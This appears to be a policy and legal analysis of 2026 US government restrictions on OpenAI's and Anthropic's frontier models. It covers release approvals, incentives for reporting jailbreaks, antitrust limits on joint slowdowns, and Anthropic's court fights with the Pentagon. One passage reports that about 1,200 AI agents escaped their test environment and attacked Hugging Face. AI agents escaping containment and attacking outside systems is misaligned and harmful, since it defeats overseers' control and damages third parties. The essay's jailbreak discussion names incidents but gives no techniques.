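OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the release at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. In a memo to staff, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a stricter arrangement in which the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays reporting by The Information, says the idea came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology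 Policy. OpenAI then told senior officials its plans, but Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed without approval from more agencies. Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here* says OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not a cap of about 20 partners.

OpenAI and The Decoder describe a request and mention no licence requirement. The executive order of 2 June was not a legal basis for requiring approval either, since the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaims authority for licensing, preclearance and permitting requirements. OpenAI could therefore have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's models offline in one evening.

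OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyberdefenders and foreign partners. It agreed to a short restriction because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July. Altman said that Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part in the approval process. He called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

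| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | Letter imposing a licence requirement, with threatened penalties | Request to limit a release |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Effect on customers | Lost models they were already using | Waited for a new model |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody outside Anthropic at first; later more than 100 US institutions for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners at first |
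| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

Officials had a reason to treat the two companies' models alike. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of exploit-writing, while using about a third as many output tokens. Sol's treatment also fits an official's earlier warning to Axios about rivals that reached Mythos's level. This makes the order against Anthropic look more like part of a wider concern about capability.

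Republic World argues that OpenAI's experience showed this was not "a one-company problem". The government's concern did extend beyond one company, but officials still dealt with each company separately and published no threshold by which a third developer could judge whether it needed approval. They had access to more models than they restricted. According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had been giving the government early access even before the executive order, and that only Meta had held out.

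The two restrictions also did little to make competition more equal. Both companies' newest models were off general sale from 26 to 30 June. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 on 1 July, eight days before the public could use Sol. Each company gained a temporary advantage from the other's restriction, and officials decided how long each advantage lasted.

Quartz also reported that Altman and the administration were still discussing a possible government equity stake in OpenAI. A stake would give the government a financial interest in delays to Anthropic's or Google's models. That would be a good reason to make it apply a published test to all three companies' models.

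### Whether people keep reporting flaws

The June order gave developers a reason to keep quiet about flaws in their own models. Suppose a shutdown of a few weeks would cost a developer $100 million. The developer finds a serious jailbreak and thinks reporting it carries a 10% risk of a shutdown, for an expected cost of $10 million. If it says nothing, there is a 5% chance that somebody else will report the jailbreak and cause the same shutdown, for an expected cost of $5 million. On these invented numbers, staying silent saves the developer an expected $5 million but could leave other people exposed to harm from attackers.

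The government can change that calculation in two ways. It could impose a $150 million penalty for concealment, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $12.5 million, more than the cost of reporting. Or it could promise companies a chance to patch a flaw before any shutdown. If that promise cut the risk of a shutdown after a voluntary report from 10% to 3%, reporting would cost $3 million on average, again less than silence.

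A competitor has the opposite incentive, because it may gain customers if officials withdraw a rival's model. The June order could therefore leave the total number of reports unchanged but make them less useful, because companies would tell officials about each other's flaws and hide their own. Independent testers may have another reason to stay silent, since many need developers' cooperation and might lose it if their findings led to a shutdown.

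If reports never have consequences, safeguards may also weaken, because strict classifiers annoy customers and a developer that expects no penalty can improve its product by relaxing them. David Sacks, who defended the June order, argued in a post of 13 September that companies have enough reason to be careful without new regulation. He said that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid unpredictable models (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). These pressures are real, but liability works poorly when a victim can't discover which model the attacker used.

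Some reporting of flaws has continued since June. FAR.AI published its results on hundreds of universal jailbreaks in July, and Anthropic had promised to notify the government promptly of significant ones. When OpenAI announced Sol, it said it had a rapid process for reproducing, assessing and fixing new jailbreaks. Engadget thinks this focus on jailbreaks probably came from what had happened to Anthropic. But a process for fixing jailbreaks doesn't commit OpenAI to disclosing them, and Anthropic made its promise under pressure.

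Published reports also can't show how many people decided not to publish. A better test would compare the number and severity of submissions to developers' bug bounties before and after 12 June, and measure how long each developer took to tell officials about serious findings.

Some evidence supports the claim that consequences improve safeguards. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol, the two models whose release the government had restricted, but found them cheaply for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference may mostly reflect work that Anthropic and OpenAI would have done anyway. Anthropic ran its bug bounty before the order, and OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 Nvidia A100 hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of its own models. But OpenAI was also preparing for a review by officials who had just restricted Anthropic, so it is hard to separate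 the two explanations.

A serious incident can also make a company restrict itself. In July about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI model, escaped their test environment, and hundreds attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. But that incident was far more dramatic than a jailbreak report, and a company may do much less about a flaw that never becomes public.

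A legal duty to report, such as California's for critical incidents, would leave the developer less choice. Tam explains in *United States* that Connecticut has adopted rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports nationally, but none has become law. A duty triggered by serious incidents would probably not cover a jailbreak that a researcher demonstrated safely in a laboratory.

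Officials could also try every serious reported technique on all comparable models. Amazon would then know that a report about Fable 5 would lead to a test of Nova, and a developer reporting its own flaw would know that its rivals faced the same test. This would make reporting less of a competitive disadvantage, though it would not remove the fear of a shutdown.

### Customers and allies look elsewhere

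Haitham Mengad, whose company Stems Labs is building AI tools for music, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 made him realise the model was "almost like a drug". He said the episode made him see open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, said that a year and a half earlier large companies might have bought only from Anthropic or only from OpenAI, but that nobody now buys from just one.

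These interviews show why a customer would want a second supplier, but not how many customers added one because of the order. Businesses were already moving towards open-weight models because of price, and most of the shift on OpenRouter came before 12 June. The order gave them another reason to switch, because a company running downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't need the US government's permission to keep using them.

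CEPA concludes that relying on American frontier AI exposes allied governments to decisions they cannot influence. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe several foreign releases that month as responses to the order. Z.AI promoted GLM-5.2 by promising access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

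The order can explain the models' advertising much better than their development. Nobody trains a competitive model from nothing in a few days, so most of the work must have started before 12 June. But Sakana evidently thought that fear of American controls would help it sell. Even the American defence contractor Palantir published a post urging customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

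Switching to an open-weight model doesn't make a country fully independent. A ministry that downloads Qwen can keep that version forever, but to get a newer model it needs either Alibaba to publish one or enough money and expertise to develop its own. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider Mythos-level models risky, China won't want them to be open either. Dawn reported that France's Mistral was largely alone among Western companies in championing open models, since Meta had stepped back.

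These moves could weaken later American controls. BIS can contact Anthropic about a hosted model and expect it to comply within hours, but it has no such control over a copy of GLM-5.2 on a server in Brazil. If a brief order persuades many foreign customers to switch permanently, the government gives up lasting influence for a few weeks of restriction.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to hold back

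If restricting one model sends users to its rivals, the leading developers could agree to restrict the same capability. Each company is free to hold back its own model, but an agreement between them is risky under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight explains that a joint promise to slow development can look like competitors agreeing to limit output or innovation.

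The law is more permissive about sharing information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers, said that properly designed exchanges of technical data on cyberthreats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably tell OpenAI about a new jailbreak. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that agreements on release dates, capabilities or investment in training carry much more antitrust risk. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would sell a model with strong exploit-writing skills before January, a court might treat that as a limit on output, even if the safety reasons were sensible.

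In September, Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as part of his plan to slow the development of frontier models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Their positions are easier to reconcile if Lehane meant exchanging information and Amodei also meant agreeing to slow development.

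The request had apparently grown by October. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors.

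Ferguson told an audience in Washington on 15 September that he was giving his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy, so the remark was not a formal decision by the administration. Mondaq traces the remark to a Reuters report of that day. The Justice Department sounded more open. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concrete concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can also review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it.

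Neither guidance nor a favourable review would stop private lawsuits. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would delay improvements to the consumers' paid subscriptions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial for agreements of this kind, so companies that want certainty would need Congress to act.

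Sacks rejected the idea, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and could slow down without anyone's permission or a suspension of antitrust law. But in the same post he said the easiest solution was for them to "agree not to build" superintelligence, and antitrust law might forbid such an agreement. If they act separately, each has to worry that the other will continue, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview.

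Smaller developers fear that a joint slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an NPR report carried by New England Public Media. An industry-wide freeze would preserve that gap. If only the leaders stopped, the institute could catch up in roughly six months at its current pace. The concern about protecting the leaders is therefore a much stronger objection to a freeze that binds everyone. Such a freeze would also keep a dangerous capability scarce for longer, because developers behind the leaders could not supply it.

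Ferguson and Sacks also disagree about how concentrated the market is. In August, before the dispute began, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, an agreement between two companies would restrict little, because the others would soon offer the same capability. If the market is a duopoly, as Sacks says, the agreement could work but would also give two companies control over how fast the best products improve.

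A capability-wide rule avoids part of this problem. If the government required every developer to withhold the same capability from unvetted customers, the companies would not need to agree on it among themselves. Smaller developers could still complain about the cost of complying, but they could take part in writing the rule and challenge it in court. Without such a rule, companies still don't know whether they can restrict capabilities jointly. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated delay of new capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

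## Retaliation and unequal treatment of one company

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the company was already suing the government over an earlier measure aimed at it alone. Some critics suspected that the export-control order was part of the same dispute. If they were right, the order may have been unconstitutional even if Fable 5 was dangerous.

### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them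 but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats don't fit together well, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

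Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

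Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), concerns sabotage and other manipulation by "any person". Companies must challenge FASCSA orders in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in a federal district court in California.

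### How the courts ruled

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 27 August she made that finding final and ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims.

Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or shut down a model that the department has installed, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and Michael had based that distrust largely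 on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Officials had also kept treating Anthropic as a partner. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin did not believe officials would do this with a company they suspected of planning sabotage. She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, which could have corrected Michael's mistake about the technology. The department remained free to buy AI from another company.

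The D.C. Circuit was much more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes them describing Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they were unwilling to manage how the military obtains AI during a war in order to spare one company a financial loss.

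On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would breach its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like § 3252, required malicious intent.

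The majority also found that the department designated Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The department had skipped procedures that FASCSA requires before a designation, but the majority considered this a harmless error.

Lin had examined what appear to be the same two incidents and found little of significance in them. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei had since told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

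The courts' readings of the two statutes are compatible, because only one mentions an adversary. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) had already questioned in March whether the government was retaliating for speech, and a refusal to sign a contract is not obviously speech. But the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA designation, while Lin also considered Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Her view is more convincing for those posts, which attacked Anthropic's opinions and went far beyond military contracts. The D.C. Circuit's view is plausible for the narrower step of keeping Claude out of the department's own systems.

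Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the FASCSA designation remains in force alongside Lin's permanent injunction against the other measures. At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its contracts but could not enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once", so the mixed result is little comfort to contractors.

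### Whether the June order continued the dispute

The most quoted evidence that retaliation played a part in the June order comes from Hegseth. According to Rozenshtein, he wrote after the order that each new day confirmed the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out. This shows that he was still hostile to the company, but he was praising his own earlier decision, and Lutnick, not Hegseth, signed the June letter.

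A court would probably give the comment little weight. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered an executive order that officials had issued with some hostile talking points. The court found no retaliation because the order itself contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had expressed their hostility in the measures themselves, but Lutnick's letter contained nothing similar.

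The other common argument is that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Its source is weaker than its wide use suggests. Rozenshtein, relaying press coverage, wrote only that the government "reportedly" had no such plans, and he named no official. The closest first-hand statement is from an administration official who told Axios that no rival had passed Mythos's bar and that any that did would have to go through the administration. That official was denying that comparable models existed, so the statement doesn't show that the government knew of such models and chose to leave them alone.

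Other reporting also suggests that the policy was not aimed only at Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* cites a report in The Information that officials had spent months considering a wider system of AI model controls based on export law.

Commerce and Treasury were involved in both disputes. Both departments had removed Anthropic's products in March. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced his department's decision, and in June he was one of the officials who argued with Amodei about Fable 5. But agencies across the government had followed Trump's instruction, so nearly any official dealing with Anthropic in June would have had some connection to the earlier dispute.

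The timing only weakly supports the retaliation theory. On 4 June Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the government's decision on whether to reconsider the designation, and Lutnick's letter arrived eight days later. But Amazon's call about the jailbreak came one day before the letter and is a much more obvious trigger.

The government's changing explanations are more suspicious. At a July hearing in the Pentagon case, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyer Michael Mongan argued that shifting reasons were strong evidence of pretext (Parloff, 2026). The same argument could apply to June, when Sacks described a jailbreak while Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence. But export law gave Lutnick no direct power to ban a product for having poor safeguards, so he may simply have chosen the closest legal ground he could find. Alasdair Phillips-Robins,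 a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote on X that export laws were "not a roving license to ban unsafe products or punish companies". That is a good reason to doubt the order's legality, but it doesn't show that Lutnick wanted to retaliate.

| | Pentagon measures, February and March | Export-control order, June |
|---|---|---|
| What happened just before | Amodei publicly refused the department's terms | Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
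| What officials wrote | Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics and rhetoric | Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| What officials said would avoid it | Accepting "all lawful uses" by the deadline, though Lin read a later government filing as conceding that this would not have been enough | Fixing the flaw or withdrawing the model |
| Treatment of OpenAI | Announced its own Pentagon deal within hours | Limited GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request two weeks later |
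| Length | Permanent, with a six-month phase-out | 18 days |

Amazon's report is the best evidence against retaliation, because it gave officials a specific technical reason to contact Anthropic that day. The earlier request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 is also evidence against it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model. But Anthropic says it got only 90 minutes and few details. If so, it couldn't realistically have complied, and the request is weak evidence of good faith.

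The limits on OpenAI suggest that officials worried about other companies' models too. The limits came after people had begun accusing the government of singling out Anthropic, so officials could have imposed them to look consistent. That explanation is less likely because the official's warning to Axios about future rivals came earlier.

The quick reversal doesn't help the government's case much, because officials who want to punish a company may be happy to make peace once it gives in. Lin made this point about the Pentagon, which kept negotiating with Anthropic while Hegseth was threatening it in public. She thought a quiet deal after a public punishment would support the claim of retaliation. The June settlement is better evidence for the government. Its published terms concern jailbreaks, testing and access for officials, and none required Anthropic to stop criticising the government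 or to accept the Pentagon's terms.

The evidence that the June order was retaliation is much weaker than the evidence Lin had about February. The old dispute may well have made officials less patient with Amodei, and it may explain why they sent Anthropic a letter but only made a request of OpenAI. But OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows whether officials would have sent it a letter too if it had refused.

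### First Amendment retaliation

The Supreme Court set out the basic test in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). A school board had declined to renew a teacher's contract after he told a radio station about the principal's memo on how teachers should dress and, in a separate incident, made obscene gestures at students. The Court held that the teacher first had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the board's decision. The board could still win by proving it would have made the same decision without the speech. The Court allowed this defence so that a bad employee could not protect his job by criticising his employer.

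Anthropic would start a retaliation case over the June action with some advantages. Amodei's criticism of the government and the company's lawsuits are protected activity, and suddenly losing their two best models would discourage most companies from speaking out. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) and later cases, courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech by its own employees and contractors. That would not help the government here, because Lutnick was regulating sales to the public, not managing a government contract.

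The retaliation claim would probably fail on motive. The order was not unlawful retaliation if Lutnick would have sent the same letter to a company that had never criticised anyone, after Amazon found the same jailbreak in its model. This holds even if Hegseth welcomed the order. The government would have to prove that Lutnick would have sent that letter, and Lin stressed that showing he could have sent it is not enough.

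Evidence about equivalent models bears on the government's motive. In the Pentagon case, once the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals, it had to explain why it had punished only Anthropic. A court could ask the same question about the government's action in June, since Anthropic found in testing that eight other models could write the exploit in the Amazon report. Officials would have a better answer this time, because Amazon had reported a problem with Fable 5 and nobody had brought them a similar report about GPT-5.5. They could also say they feared what a worse jailbreak might expose.

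Vague complaints about a company's attitude would weaken that answer. One source told Axios that the real problem in June was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". This could mean that Anthropic was slow to fix a flaw, which is conduct, or that Amodei had argued with officials, which comes close to the "trust" argument that Lin rejected. At the July hearing she asked whether the government could end the contracts of everyone who had criticised the president, on the ground that it no longer trusted them, and its lawyer said that it would depend on the facts.

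No court considered any of this for the June order. Anthropic didn't sue, and its customer Legion LegalTech, which did, dropped its case.

### Unequal treatment and informal pressure

A company can also complain of unequal treatment without proving that the government disliked its speech. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), Grace Olech wanted to connect to the village water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it usually asked for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one". She had to show that the village had intentionally treated her differently from people in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so.

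Anthropic could argue that OpenAI was in a similar position because GPT-5.5 could produce the same output. The government would answer that the model underlying Fable 5 was the best at exploiting vulnerabilities, as Anthropic itself claimed. Under this test, the government doesn't have to prove that its reason was correct. The reason only has to be conceivable and rational, and a new report about one company's safeguards almost certainly meets that standard.

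The Supreme Court also limited such claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). Its example was a police officer who tickets one speeding driver and lets others go. The driver can't escape the ticket by pointing to the others, because the officer has to choose whom to stop. Deciding which model to restrict after a warning is a similar judgement, so *Olech* is probably the least promising basis for a claim.

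*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure without a formal order. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to go easier on insurers' legal violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't use threats of government action to make private companies punish or suppress someone else's speech. To decide whether an official made such a threat, courts look at what the official said, whether the official has power over the company, and how the company understood the message.

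Hegseth's boycott resembles the conduct in *Vullo*, because he threatened contractors' military business to cut them off from Anthropic. The June events fit less well. On the 1pm call, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw its own models, apparently for safety reasons. Their later request to OpenAI also carried an implied threat, because it came so soon after the order against Anthropic. But either company would have to show that officials were trying to suppress or punish speech. Limiting help with hacking would be a poor example of that, even if courts eventually decide that some of a model's answers count as speech.

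The settlement creates a more serious risk because Lutnick can restore the licence requirement without following any published criteria, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about what it says. If an official told the company that its licence depended on criticising less, Anthropic would have a strong case under *Vullo* even before any new order.

### What courts can review

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". Lin set aside the § 3252 designation partly on that ground. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from this kind of review.

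The June order applied to one model, so the most natural objection is that officials ignored important evidence by not checking whether unrestricted models could do the same thing. That is a standard "arbitrary and capricious" argument, which the exemption in § 4821 rules out.

A company can still bring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court. A company can also argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but courts accept that argument only when the violation is obvious. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company seeking removal from a BIS blacklist, because it had not shown such a violation. Legion's claim that Lutnick had exceeded his powers would have faced the same standard. Its best argument would have been that subscribers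 never receive an export, because that concerns the statute's limits rather than the quality of the evidence.

Anthropic could also have made a due process claim like the one it won in California. Lin found that no emergency justified acting without notice in February. Lutnick could have pointed to a jailbreak of a model already in public use, which is a better reason for haste. But officials could have sent Anthropic the Amazon report during the hours they spent arguing with the company.

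### When the law allows singling out

The government can restrict one named company if that company poses a particular risk. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. Kaspersky argued that this was a bill of attainder, a law by which legislators punish a named person without a trial. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit ruled that Congress was protecting federal computer systems, not punishing the company. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and the Russian government might have used Kaspersky's to get into those systems. The ban on bills of attainder applies to legislation, so it would not have helped Anthropic against a letter from Lutnick.

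In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. ByteDance had to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but found that Congress had a good reason unrelated to what people said on TikTok. Congress wanted to keep China from obtaining sensitive data on some 170 million American users.

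TikTok objected that other companies also collect large amounts of data. The Court replied that the government doesn't have to solve a whole problem at once, and that TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently. This rule is sensible because officials often learn about one danger before others, and a court that demanded complete coverage would stop them from acting until they understood every similar product. But a large gap in coverage can still make judges doubt the official reason, as when a government restricts one product for safety and ignores an identical one indefinitely.

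Foreign ownership made both cases easier for the government. Outsiders can usually check it, it doesn't depend on the company's opinions, and most American competitors don't share it. It also lasts until the owner sells, whereas a company's lead in capability may last only a few weeks.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies, and the danger Lutnick described in June came from foreign users, who could try to get access to either company's models. To distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, he needed a further fact, such as a capability that only Mythos 5 had or a jailbreak that worked only on Fable 5. Either could justify a control on one company, but officials would have to test rival models to confirm it. A company's willingness to cooperate is a riskier basis for a control, because officials can easily mistake disagreement for danger.

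The D.C. Circuit's September ruling shows that the government can sometimes single out an American company without proving hostile intent. But that case concerned the military's own purchases, and a customer can reject a supplier for many reasons that would not justify banning the supplier from selling to everyone else.

### Legality and effectiveness

None of these tests directly addresses whether a restriction will stop attackers. The order would probably have been lawful if Lutnick had clear authority over hosted models and sent the June letter purely because of Amazon's report. But it would still have prevented very little if attackers could get the same exploit from GPT-5.5.

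A restriction on one company can also protect people and still be unlawful. Suppose Mythos 5 could break into hospital networks and no other model could, but Lutnick restricted it only because Amodei had criticised the president. The order would protect hospitals but violate the First Amendment. Lutnick could defend it by proving that he would have issued it because of the danger alone, but in this example he wouldn't have. A new order based on the danger could be lawful, so hospitals might not be exposed for long if a court struck down the first one.

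Whether a company-specific control works depends largely on what rival models can do, but in court, evidence about those models mainly helps to show what officials were thinking. A judge who believes that Lutnick acted in good faith may uphold the order without deciding whether GPT-5.5 is equivalent to Fable 5. If Congress wants officials to compare models before restricting one, it will have to require the comparison by law and let courts enforce that requirement despite § 4821.
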